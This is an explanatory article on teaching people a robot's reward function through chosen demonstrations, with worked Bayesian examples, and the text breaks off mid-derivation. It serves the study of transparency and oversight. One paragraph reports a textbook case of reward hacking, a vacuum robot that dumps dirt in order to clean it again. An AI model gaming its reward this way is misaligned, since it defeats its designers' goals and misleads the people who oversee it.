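# How a robot's behaviour can teach people its objective

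## The basic idea and the terms it needs

People can infer a robot's objective by watching what it does, much as they infer one another's aims. The robot's designers can speed this up by choosing which behaviour to show. Robotics researchers developed the idea between 2016 and 2019, in work that used simulated cars.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) begins with a passenger in a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. Another car is in the way, so the self-driving car can either brake and merge behind it or speed up and cut in ahead. Braking gives the passenger some reason to think that safety counts for much more than speed in how the car drives, while cutting in suggests the opposite. If the lane were empty, a cautious car and an aggressive one would both move straight across, and the passenger would learn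 nothing about the trade-off. The same is true on a clear highway, where both cars would stay in their lane at the speed limit.

### The terms, on one stretch of road

The car's *objective* is what it is trying to achieve, in this case getting into the right-hand lane soon without coming too close to anyone. The trade-offs it makes between these aims reflect its objective. A *reward function* expresses the objective in numbers by scoring a state, an action or a whole drive, and the car looks for the behaviour with the highest total score.

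Most work in this area builds the reward function out of *features* and *weights*. Features are the measurable aspects of behaviour that the function counts. For the simulated car, Huang and colleagues used closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. Weights fix how much each feature counts, and whether it counts for or against. To get the reward, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. In symbols:

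R = θᵀφ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

Here φ stands for the features and θ for the weights. A designer can make the features as complicated as the task demands, so the form is less restrictive than it looks.

An *environment* is one particular situation in which the car acts, defined by the lanes, the other car's path and the starting position. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions the car goes through in one environment. A *policy* gives the car's action in every state, including states that never come up on this trip. A *demonstration* is a trajectory shown to a person or machine that learns from it. The *observer* is the passenger, who watches the car and forms a belief about the reward function.

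In an invented example, only two features matter, closeness to the other car and time lost. Both have negative weights, so they act as penalties.

| Trajectory | Closeness | Time lost | Reward if the weights are −4 and −1 | Reward if the weights are −1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in ahead | 3 | 1 | −13 | −4 |
| Merge behind | 1 | 4 | −8 | −5 |

The car merges behind with weights of −4 on closeness and −1 on lost time, but cuts in if both weights are −1. A passenger who sees it merge behind can conclude that its objective penalises a unit of closeness at least one and a half times as much as a unit of lost time, because at any lower ratio cutting in would have scored higher. The passenger can't conclude more than that, because weights of −40 and −10, or −2 and −1, would have produced the same drive.

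If the same car meets a wider gap, where cutting in means a closeness of only 2, it will merge behind only if its objective weights closeness more than three times as heavily as lost time. The passenger knows only that the ratio is at least one and a half, so they can't yet predict what the car will do. Seeing the car handle the wider gap would further narrow the range of possible ratios.

Researchers usually model how a passenger learns the car's objective as Bayesian inference, a rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The *prior* is what the passenger believes before the car moves, perhaps that most self-driving cars are timid. The *likelihood* is how probable the passenger would find this drive if the car had a particular set of weights, so each candidate set has its own likelihood. The *posterior* is what the passenger believes after the drive. It favours candidates that were plausible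 beforehand and also made the drive probable.

The likelihood here describes what the passenger expects a car to do. Two people can watch the same merge and draw different conclusions because they have different ideas of how a cautious car would drive. Teaching by demonstration therefore requires an assumption about how the observer draws conclusions, called the *learner model*.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, with the roles exchanged

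Machines were making this kind of inference about people well before researchers asked people to make it about machines. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works out a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning works out good behaviour from rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found the same difficulty as in the invented example, which is that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy.

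Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was attractive because writing a reward function by hand is harder than it looks. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a designer who tries to specify a safe merge by giving +1 to actions that bring the two cars' speeds together and −1 to actions that increase the difference. This reward covers speed but not how much room to keep from the cars in front and behind, so the designer is back to tuning by trial and error. With IRL, the designer can record good drivers and let an algorithm find the trade-offs. In a well-known early application, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

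Four years after Ng and Russell's work, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function. The algorithm may never recover that function, so it is more useful to someone who wants a machine that drives well than to someone who wants to know what the driver cares about.

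Huang and colleagues reverse the roles in the inference problem, so that the robot has the reward function and the person infers it by watching the robot. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) covers both directions by describing interaction as a two-player game in which neither the human nor the robot necessarily knows the other's reward function. Each has to make inferences about the other, and people have to do so whether or not anyone has designed the robot to help them.

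In one respect, the inference is harder for a person than for a machine. A machine can do it exactly, at least in principle, because it can have a precise record of the trajectory and the environment, while a passenger has only the view through a window. People also can't reliably tell a perfect trajectory from one that is very slightly worse, so a method that relies on that distinction will predict conclusions they never reach.

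The agent being observed can cooperate, which gives the observer more to work with. Classic IRL assumes that the demonstrator simply does the task well, as if nobody were learning from it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied humans who teach robots and proved that this is generally not the best way to teach. For example, someone who efficiently makes a cup of coffee while the robot watches never shows it where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. A good teacher will give up some reward on a particular action to convey more information.

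In the driving work, the teaching algorithm instead chooses the environment. The car always behaves optimally by its own reward function and never exaggerates, so the algorithm picks situations where optimal behaviour reveals more about that function, such as a lane with another car in it rather than an empty one. This suits a simulator, where the algorithm can set up any traffic. It would often be impractical on a real road, so Huang (2019) suggests in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, the dissertation that grew out of this work, that the training phase may have to take place in simulation.

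### Three versions of one paper

*Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a 2016 workshop paper by Huang, Held and colleagues, introduced the idea, and its abstract outlines most of the approach. According to the abstract, earlier work with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had people teaching machines and assumed exact inference. People won't infer a robot's objective exactly, so a good set of examples should allow for that while also covering the different strategies the robot can use. In 2012, Cakmak and Lopes had already chosen examples for a learner that runs IRL, but their learner was a machine.

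The 2017 conference paper proposed several models of how people learn from examples and tested them with people who watched a simulated car and then predicted its driving. The journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2019), added a stronger model of this learning and an analysis of what happens when the teacher's assumptions about the learner are wrong. Both additions address the conference paper's finding that none of its models fully captured how people extrapolate from what they see.

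### What the person has to learn

Huang and colleagues say that people can anticipate what a robot will do in new situations if they understand its objective function well. This understanding is an implicit, qualitative grasp of the trade-offs the robot makes. People don't need to be able to write down the formula, or even to assign the right reward to a given action. They understand the objective well enough if they can predict what the robot will do in a situation where they haven't seen it act.

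Teaching people a robot's objective, rather than only showing them what it does, prepares them for situations they haven't seen. In a factory, as Huang notes, one can list every situation and the robot's response to each, but nobody can do that for traffic or the crowd in a hotel lobby. Arora and Doshi report Russell's similar argument that, for machines, a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward function behind it still applies.

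Another shortcut, showing people the reward function's numerical weights, may not be enough for them to work out how the robot will behave. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that finding the behaviour that maximises a reward function takes planning, which people may find hard to do precisely, especially when the features are many or hard to define. The paper also cites evidence that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

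A qualitative grasp of the objective, such as "this car is cautious", is enough to predict that the car will yield when the gap is tight. But predicting what it will do at the wider gap in the invented example requires knowing whether the ratio of penalties is above or below three. So the claim is most plausible when the options differ a lot, and weaker for close calls. It also assumes that the robot optimises a single reward function. Huang explicitly restricts the method to policies that optimise an objective perfectly, because only then are the trade-offs consistent from one situation to the next.

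### Why anyone wants this

The most obvious reason to teach people a robot's objective is their comfort. If a self-driving car brakes suddenly to give way, a passenger who expected it to do so will stay calm, but one who didn't may be frightened even though the manoeuvre was safe.

Knowing a robot's objective can help people coordinate with it. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) compared ways of moving a robot that shares a physical task with a person. Motion planned to make the robot's intent clear led to more fluent collaboration than motion planned to match what the person expected, and purely functional motion could harm coordination. The study supports the case for teaching objectives only indirectly, because a robot's intent during a single task is simpler to convey than a full set of trade-offs. It does show that people who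 work beside a robot use its movements as evidence of its intent, and do worse when the movements are poor evidence.

People also have to decide when to rely on a machine. Huang describes a safety driver, the person who sits in an autonomous car ready to take over. She may fail to intervene because she wrongly expects the car to cope with a dangerous situation, or grab the wheel unnecessarily because an unusual but safe manoeuvre startles her. Time in the car would correct both errors, but it might take hours or days of ordinary driving, during which she would be relying on a poor understanding of the car. Exposure is also not always enough. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, found that watching a robot made its motion significantly more predictable to people, but that the benefit depended on how natural the motion was.

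The subject matters to AI safety because a robot's behaviour may help people discover that it has acquired the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its optimal policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. An owner who saw the robot only while it was picking up dirt might notice nothing wrong, but would discover the problem after seeing what it does with a full dustbag and a clean floor. Someone who sees the mistake in time can correct it, and Huang hopes that well-chosen examples will help people check whether a system's objective matches what its designers and users want.

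## How watching behaviour changes a belief about the reward function

A teacher who wants to choose revealing examples has to predict what an observer will believe after seeing each one. Huang and colleagues make that prediction with Bayes' rule. Write θ for a candidate set of weights and ξ₁, …, ξₙ for the trajectories the observer has watched in n environments. Then:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × P(ξ₂ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

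P(θ) is the prior, the other terms on the right are the likelihoods of the individual trajectories, and the left-hand side is the posterior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each candidate's right-hand side by the total over all candidates gives the posterior.

### A delivery robot and three candidate costs

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a delivery robot whose reward function weighs crossing mud against taking more steps. In a simplified version, each step reduces the reward by 1 and each mud square reduces it by a further c. The observer knows that c is 1, 3 or 5 and initially thinks each is equally likely. The true value is 3.

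In environment A, one mud square lies on the direct route, and going round it takes two extra steps. The robot goes round, because two extra steps reduce its reward less than the mud would. In environment B, going round one mud square takes four extra steps, so the robot crosses the mud.

Suppose first that the observer is exact and assumes the robot always picks the best route. A robot with c = 1 would have crossed the mud in A, so the observer rules out 1 and gives 3 and 5 probability one half each. A robot with c = 5 would have gone round in B, so the observer also rules out 5 and is certain that c is 3.

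Now suppose the observer thinks the robot only tends to pick the better route, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(reward). The steps that both routes share cancel out, so the probabilities depend only on the difference in reward. In A, going round earns c − 2 more reward than crossing, so the probability of going round is 1/(1 + e^−(c−2)). For c = 3 that is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. In B, crossing earns 4 − c more than going round, so the probability of crossing is 1/(1 + e^−(4−c)).

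| | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of going round in A | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Belief after A | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Probability of crossing in B | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Belief after A and B | 0.245 | 0.51 | 0.245 |

After seeing the robot go round in A, this observer favours c = 5, which is wrong. Going round is the best route whether c is 3 or 5, but a robot with c = 5 would lose more by crossing, so the observer expects that robot to go round more reliably. Seeing the robot cross in B corrects the mistake.

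More demonstrations like A would make the observer's belief less accurate. After ten of them, the observer would put about 93% probability on c = 5. After five demonstrations of A and five of B, the observer would put about 95% on the right answer, so the observer needs evidence on both sides.

Watching the robot in an environment without mud doesn't change the observer's beliefs. The robot's behaviour there has the same probability under all three values of c, so the observer multiplies every belief by the same number, and dividing by the total cancels it. The empty lane in the driving example is uninformative for the same reason.

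### Why the likelihoods multiply

Multiplying the probabilities of trajectories from different environments is correct if, once the robot's weights are known, its trajectory in one environment gives no further clue to its trajectory in another. Huang and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that the weights contain all the information needed to calculate how probable a trajectory is.

For someone who doesn't know the weights, seeing one route changes the prediction for another. The observer in the table would give the robot a 65% chance of crossing the mud in B before seeing A, and 54% after. The change comes entirely from a changed belief about c. Someone who knew from the start that c was 3 would say 73% both times.

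Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) makes a similar argument about single actions. It assumes the expert's policy is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time or in response to earlier events. Each action then depends only on the current state and the reward function, so the probabilities of the actions multiply. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the argument to several environments. The trajectories are independent given the reward function and how each environment responds to actions.

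The result of a robot's action can depend partly on chance. A wheel might slip in the mud, for example, and the probability of the trajectory includes the probability of the slip. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the calculation can leave such terms out because they are the same under every candidate reward function, so they cancel when the observer divides by the total.

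The argument fails for a robot that is still learning, because its weights may change between trips. It is also doubtful when the observer knows that a teacher chose the demonstrations. The formula treats A and B as situations that simply came up, but such an observer could ask why the teacher picked those two. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a Bayesian learner that takes into account that a teacher chose its examples, and it learned more efficiently from informative demonstrations than a standard one did.

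### What the observer has to know already

In the mud example, the observer only has to work out the weights on the features. They already know that the features are mud and steps, where the mud is, how long the alternatives are, and that the robot is trying to maximise its reward, even if they allow for slips. Lee and colleagues make the same general assumption that the person knows everything about the decision problem except the weights, and they told the participants in their study what the features were before teaching began. Huang and colleagues also assume that people know the features, and left the question of how a robot and a person might come to agree on them for later work.

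If any of these assumptions fails, the observer can reach a wrong answer or none at all. Someone who doesn't know that mud matters sees the robot in A take two extra steps for no apparent reason. If every candidate they are considering penalizes steps, an exact observer has to eliminate all of them. Every likelihood is then zero, so the total is zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. An observer who allows for slips still gets an answer, but may wrongly conclude that this robot's penalty for each step is very small.

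The resulting belief also depends on the prior, and no general rule determines which prior to use. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably carry little reward, and one with peaks at both ends of the range when only a few states are goals. They designed these priors for a machine learner. When the learner is a person, the teacher has to guess what prior that person already holds.

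Suppose the observer initially believes that delivery robots usually have a low penalty for mud, and assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to c = 1, 3 and 5. An exact observer with this prior still becomes certain after demonstrations A and B. After the same demonstrations, the observer who allows for slips assigns 0.45 to c = 1 and 0.47 to c = 3, and so is almost undecided between them.

### Models of an imperfect observer

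Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, P(ξ | θ), which in IRL depends on how the learner thinks the demonstrator behaves. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each model of the demonstrator gives a different likelihood function. Huang and colleagues compared several likelihood functions for a human observer, beginning with exact elimination, in which the likelihood is 1 if the trajectory ξ is optimal under the candidate weights θ and 0 if it isn't.

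Exact elimination is plausible in the example with two routes and a patch of mud, but much less so in driving, where nearly any change in the weights slightly shifts the best trajectory. In the simulator, Huang and colleagues found an environment in which every wrong candidate would have produced a slightly different drive. That one example was enough for an exact observer to identify the correct reward function, but a real passenger would miss such small differences.

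The other models ask how far the observed trajectory is from the one that the candidate weights would have produced. Call this distance d. Huang and colleagues considered two ways in which it might affect the observer:

- **Elimination beyond a threshold.** The observer keeps a candidate if d is no greater than some tolerance τ, and drops it otherwise.
- **Gradual down-weighting.** The likelihood is proportional to e^(−λd), so a candidate becomes less probable as the distance grows but never disappears. A larger λ means a stricter observer.

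They combined these with three distance measures. The *reward-based* distance is how much less reward the observed trajectory earns than the best one, if the candidate weights are correct. It suits an observer who has trouble telling which of two trajectories scores higher. The *Euclidean* distance is the average gap between the robot's states at each moment on the two trajectories. It suits an observer who has trouble telling similar movements apart. The *strategy-based* distance is zero if both trajectories follow the same broad plan, such as merging behind the other car, and infinite if they don't. It suits an observer who ignores details such as how close the car came while merging.

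Two effects and three distances make six combinations but only five distinct models, because a distance of zero or infinity gives the same result under either effect. Exact elimination is the reward-based threshold with τ = 0.

The mud example shows how the distances can give different results. A robot with c = 1 that went round in A would give up a reward of 1, and so would a robot with c = 5 that crossed in B. These mistakes are equal under the reward-based distance. On a grid, though, a two-step detour passes one square to the side of the direct route, and a four-step detour passes two. An observer who judges by the shape of the path will therefore find it easier to reject c = 5 after seeing the robot cross in B than to reject c = 1 after seeing it go round in A.

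A tolerant observer may learn nothing. With a reward-based threshold of 1, neither A nor B eliminates any candidate. The teacher would have to show a choice that affects the reward more, such as two mud squares in a row with a four-step detour around both. The robot would take the detour. If c were 1, this would lose 2 units of reward, which is enough for the observer to eliminate c = 1.

| Observer | After A: belief in c = 1, 3, 5 | After A and B |
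|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Reward threshold, τ = 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Gradual by reward, λ = 1 | 0.14, 0.37, 0.49 | 0.245, 0.51, 0.245 |
| Gradual by reward, λ = 5 | 0.003, 0.497, 0.500 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 |

The choice of τ or λ can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Huang and colleagues set these values by reasoning that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two, rather than by estimating them from people's answers. For each model, they tried values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and took the one that led the teaching algorithm to select the largest number of distinct examples, provided that the examples after the first raised the probability of the true weights by at least 0.1. This is a sensible starting point, but when people learned better from examples chosen with one model than with another (the Euclidean threshold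 did best), part of the difference could be due to how well this procedure set τ or λ.

### The same formula as maximum-entropy IRL

Gradual down-weighting by reward is an existing method with a new interpretation. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn the preferences of drivers who don't always take the best route. They had location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles.

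Many different probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which is the distribution that expresses no preference between routes beyond what is necessary to match those averages. When the outcome of each action is certain, it takes this form:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(θᵀφ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

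Here θᵀφ(ξ) is the reward of route ξ, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(reward) over all available routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with the same reward are equally probable, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. In the mud example, the observer who allowed for slips used this formula with two routes.

To see the link with Huang and colleagues' model, let ξ* be the best trajectory under the candidate weights θ. The reward-based distance is then d = θᵀφ(ξ*) − θᵀφ(ξ), and so:

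e^(−λd) = exp(λθᵀφ(ξ)) × exp(−λθᵀφ(ξ*))

The last factor depends on the candidate weights but not on the trajectory, so it cancels when we divide these values by their sum over all possible trajectories to get probabilities. This leaves the maximum-entropy formula, with λ setting the scale of the rewards. In A with c = 1, for example, going round gives up 1 and crossing gives up 0, so the probability of going round is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.27, as in the first table.

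The cancellation depends on the division. Huang and colleagues found that the division made very little difference in their experiments and left it out. It makes some difference in the mud example. Without it, the observer's beliefs would be 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42 after A, and 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 after both demonstrations. An observer using the undivided formula never favours the wrong value, because going round in A is optimal for both c = 3 and c = 5, so both receive the maximum score.

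Ziebart and colleagues attribute the noise to the demonstrator, who sometimes takes a worse route. Huang and colleagues assume that the robot's behaviour is perfect and attribute the noise to the observer, who can't quite tell whether it is. The formula is the same, but the difference matters in practice. If c were 3, a taxi driver who did make such mistakes would cross the mud in A about 27% of the time, and an observer who saw those crossings would have no reason to move towards believing that c = 5. A robot that makes no mistakes goes round every time, and an observer who expected a few crossings takes their absence as evidence that c is very high, which is why ten copies of A were so misleading.

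Multiplying the probabilities from separate observations is also harder to justify when the noise is in the observer's judgement instead of the driver's behaviour. A driver's slips can be independent from one trip to the next, but a person who misjudges a route will probably misjudge it the same way when they see it again. They therefore learn little from the repeat, yet the formula counts it as new evidence.

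Models also differ in what they assume the demonstrator is choosing between. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood applies the exponential rule to each action, using the total future reward that the action makes possible, whereas maximum-entropy IRL applies it to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Choosing among whole routes gives each a probability of one third, while choosing turn by turn gives one half to the route with a different first turn and a quarter to each of the others. The two rules agree in the mud example because it has only one fork, but in a larger road network an observer's conclusions could depend on which kind of choice they imagine the robot making.

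### Demonstrations as constraints on the weights

For an exact observer, each demonstration's contribution can be drawn as its *behaviour equivalence class*, the set of reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour is still optimal. If the observer has a uniform prior, they end up with a uniform belief over the reward functions that belong to the class of every demonstration they have seen.

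When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between the observed trajectory ξ and an alternative ξ′ gives one inequality:

θᵀ(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0

The robot's choice scores at least as well as the alternative. The weights that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a straight boundary through the origin, a region called a *half-space*. With two weights the boundary is a line, and with three it is a plane.

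Let m be the weight on mud and s the weight on steps, so that the robot's true weights are m = −3 and s = −1. In A, going round costs two extra steps and crossing costs one mud square. The robot went round, so 2s ≥ m. In B the robot crossed a mud square when it could have taken four extra steps, so m ≥ 4s. Together:

4s ≤ m ≤ 2s

If the penalty for each step is 1, the penalty for the mud is between 2 and 4. On a graph of m against s, the two half-spaces overlap in a thin wedge that contains the true weights. Of the three candidates in the example, only c = 3 falls inside the wedge.

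A alone doesn't rule out some odd weights. For example, m = 0 and s = 1 satisfy 2s ≥ m, but they describe a robot that doesn't mind mud and earns reward for every step. An observer can rule these weights out by comparing the robot's path with a longer, wandering one, which the robot would have taken if steps earned reward. Lee and colleagues get the same result in their example by assuming that people already expect each action to reduce the reward.

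Doubling every weight changes none of the inequalities, so *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1. This also excludes the reward function in which every weight is zero, which would make all behaviour optimal. With two weights, the possible reward functions form a circle. With three, such as weights for mud, steps and recharging the battery, they form the surface of a sphere. Each demonstration rules out part of the surface, and the paper measures how informative the demonstration was by the area that remains.

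The area of the reward functions that remain possible is convenient to calculate, but it is an imperfect guide to how well an observer can predict the robot. In the two-weight version of the mud example, an observer who knows that steps cost something starts with half the circle, or 180 degrees. A reduces this to about 27 degrees, and B reduces it further to about 12.5. A accounts for most of the reduction, but it leaves the observer with no upper limit on the cost of mud. Every reward function in which mud costs more than four steps fits into an arc of only 14 degrees, so the area remaining after A is small even though the observer can't say what the robot will do in B.

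Where a demonstration starts can matter as much as the layout. Brown and Niekum, building on Ng and Russell's result, define the class for a whole policy as well as for a single demonstration. The policy's class is never larger than a demonstration's, because it includes the constraints from every state. Their example is a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, in which the robot avoids the grey cell. One demonstration showed that grey was no better than white, but left it possible that they were equally bad. A demonstration starting in the top right cell would have given the same constraints as the whole policy. Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour.

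The observer also has to think of the alternatives. Standard IRL generates them by changing one action and then following the best policy from there. In an environment like B, that might mean stepping sideways and then going through the mud anyway. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that people are unlikely to think of such a path, since a robot with a reason to step aside would avoid the mud altogether. Someone who has just watched A is more likely to compare the robot's route with a full detour.

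The paper therefore samples weights from the model of the person's current belief, works out the best route for each, and uses those routes as the alternatives. A method will overestimate what people learn from a demonstration if it assumes they consider every possible comparison, and it can underestimate what they learn if it leaves out the comparison they would naturally make.

### Keeping the belief current when the observer gets it wrong

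Once an exact observer has ruled something out, no later evidence can bring it back. This is a problem when the teacher can check what a real person has learned. Suppose someone has seen A and B, and the teacher then shows them a new layout in which going round one mud square takes two steps. They predict that the robot will cross the mud. This prediction makes sense only if they think the penalty for a mud square is at most two steps, but under the exact model, they have already learned that it is at least two. The only value left is exactly 2, where the routes tie, and a clearer mistake would rule out every value.

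Gradual down-weighting avoids this trap because it never eliminates a candidate completely. But Lee and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues only adjust the probabilities of a fixed set of candidates. If the person's actual belief falls between two of them, the model can't represent it. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues), add that such methods need the true reward function to be in the set, and that the computation they require grows in proportion to the set's size. Their model of the observer draws fresh samples from the posterior instead. They demonstrated it on a small grid with three goals, and had not yet tried it with people.

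Lee and colleagues use a *particle filter*, a standard technique for tracking something uncertain as evidence arrives. Each particle is one set of weights that the person might believe the robot has. It also carries an importance, which is its share of the overall belief. The filter handles new evidence in the following steps:

1. Turn the evidence into half-space constraints. A demonstration gives several, one for each alternative that the person is likely to consider. A wrong answer to a test gives one, from comparing it with the correct answer.
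2. Multiply each particle's importance by a number that depends on where it lies. All particles on the side that fits the evidence get the same number. On the other side, the number falls off exponentially with distance from the boundary.
3. Add up the importance of all the particles. If the total is below a threshold, the evidence conflicts badly with the whole current belief, and the filter resets.
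4. Otherwise, rescale the importances so that they add up to 1, and check whether a few particles now hold most of the total. If so, draw a new set of particles that favours the important ones.

The check in the last step uses the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared importances. Three particles with equal importance have an effective sample size of 3. If their importances are 0.14, 0.37 and 0.49, it is about 2.5, and if one particle has all the importance, it is 1. Drawing a new set puts more particles where the person's belief now seems to be, so the filter can distinguish between nearby values there.

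After A and B, most particles put the penalty for mud between two and four steps, but the person's wrong prediction fits only a penalty of two or less. Particles just above two lose a little weight and those near four lose more, so the estimate of the person's belief moves towards a lower penalty. The teacher can then choose another demonstration like A, which the exact model would have treated as redundant for someone who had already learned from A. When the person sees the correction, the filter can move the estimate back up.

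The gradual fall-off in the second step serves much the same purpose as λ in Huang and colleagues' work. It allows for a person who misread a demonstration, or who understood the robot's objective but made a mistake in planning the route. The teacher can't tell from a single wrong answer which of these happened, and the filter records both as a change in what the person believes about the weights. Lee and colleagues' user study tested the filter only as part of a complete teaching method with tests, feedback and extra demonstrations. Its results are therefore evidence about how well the method teaches, but they don't establish how closely the particles matched what the participants believed.

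## Choosing behaviour that reveals the objective

A robot can do its job perfectly for a long time without revealing its trade-offs, as the delivery robot does wherever the ground is dry. A teacher can put the robot in more revealing environments, like A and B in the mud example, while it still maximises its reward. The robot can also give up some reward to behave in a way that makes its objective easier to infer.

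According to Huang, whether a robot changes the setting or alters its behaviour depends on how much control it has over its surroundings. If it can't change the setting, it can only exaggerate its motion. In a simulator it could do both, but Huang left exaggeration out of the driving work to simplify it.

A small grid shows why the choice of setting matters. The teacher can vary only the robot's starting square. A dark blue goal is worth 10, a light blue goal is worth 1, and every grey square carries a penalty of 10. The observer doesn't know which goal is worth more or whether grey squares carry a penalty, so there are four candidate reward functions. If the robot starts next to the dark blue goal, it steps in and the observer learns nothing about grey squares. If it starts next to the light blue goal, it ignores that goal and walks around the grey squares to the dark blue one. That single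 trajectory concentrates the observer's belief on the true reward function.

### Legible motion

In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa described *legible* motion for robots that reach for things. Legible motion makes the robot's goal clear as early as possible. It differs from *predictable* motion, which is what an onlooker would expect if they already knew the robot's goal.

The standard example has two objects side by side on a table. A robot that reaches efficiently for the right-hand object moves straight towards it, and early in the reach an onlooker could easily think it was going for the other one. According to Robohub, Dragan and her colleagues modelled how people infer a goal from a motion, then used an optimiser to adjust the trajectory so that the correct inference was as probable as possible. The resulting reach swings out further to the right than it needs to. The optimisation produced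 this exaggeration, a principle of Disney animation, without anyone specifying it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a longer path can make the robot's goal clearer. Suppose the hand starts 40 cm back from the line of the objects, which are 10 cm to the left and 10 cm to the right of centre. For each object, the onlooker considers how much longer the hand's path would be than a direct one if the hand were going there. Every extra 5 cm divides that object's probability by about 2.7. Halfway through a straight reach to the right, the onlooker thinks there is a 71% chance that the hand is going for the right-hand object. If the hand is instead 12 cm to the right of centre when it is halfway to the line of the objects, that probability is 87%. The whole path is then 43.4 cm long instead of 41.2, or about 5% longer. A wider swing would make the goal clearer still but lengthen the path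 further, so someone has to decide how much extra movement to accept.

Conveying a goal is easier than conveying reward weights. The example has only two possible goals, and once the hand arrives, the onlooker no longer needs to know which it was. Weights can take any value and apply to every later situation. An onlooker who knows that the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup still doesn't know how close it will pass to someone's arm on its way to the next cup. Dragan lists conveying goals and conveying weights as separate pieces of work. She and her colleagues write the need to be understood directly into the robot's objective, which she regards as a shortcut. In principle, a robot that planned its interaction with a person well enough would make itself clear whenever that helped.

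Exaggeration can even mislead an observer about the weights. In environment A, the delivery robot needs two extra steps to avoid the mud. Suppose it takes four, to make the avoidance obvious. An observer who compares this route only with crossing will conclude that the penalty for a mud square is at least that of four steps, when it is actually that of three. If the observer also notices the two-step detour, no penalty on steps can explain the route.

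Altered behaviour is most useful when the robot can't do the task. In another of Huang's grids, walls cut the robot off from both goals. None of its actions earns any reward, so a standard planner gives it no reason to move. Huang assumed that people would take closeness to a goal as a sign that the robot values it, and searched for the trajectory from which such an observer would learn the most. The robot went to the wall near the better goal and moved back and forth there. One such trajectory raised the probability that the modelled observer gave to the true explanation, which included the walls, above 0.95. She applied the same idea to a robot arm that can't lift a heavy cup. The hand stays in place while the elbow rises, which suggests what the robot is trying to do and why it is failing.

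### Selecting environments as a teaching problem

Choosing environments for the car is a problem in *machine teaching*. Machine learning infers a model from data, whereas in machine teaching the teacher already knows what the learner should believe and looks for examples that will lead the learner to that belief.

Write θ* for the robot's true weights and ξᵢ for its optimal trajectory in environment Eᵢ. Huang and colleagues look for the sequence of environments E₁, …, Eₙ that maximises

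P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

which is the observer's posterior belief in the true weights. The robot knows its own weights, so it can work out every trajectory in advance.

In her dissertation, Huang derives this target from a measure of how wrong the observer is. If b(θ*) is the observer's current belief in the true weights, the measure is −log b(θ*), which is zero when the observer is certain of the truth and grows as their belief in it shrinks. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) A demonstration that moves the belief from bₜ to bₜ₊₁ therefore improves the observer's understanding by

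log bₜ₊₁(θ*) − log bₜ(θ*)

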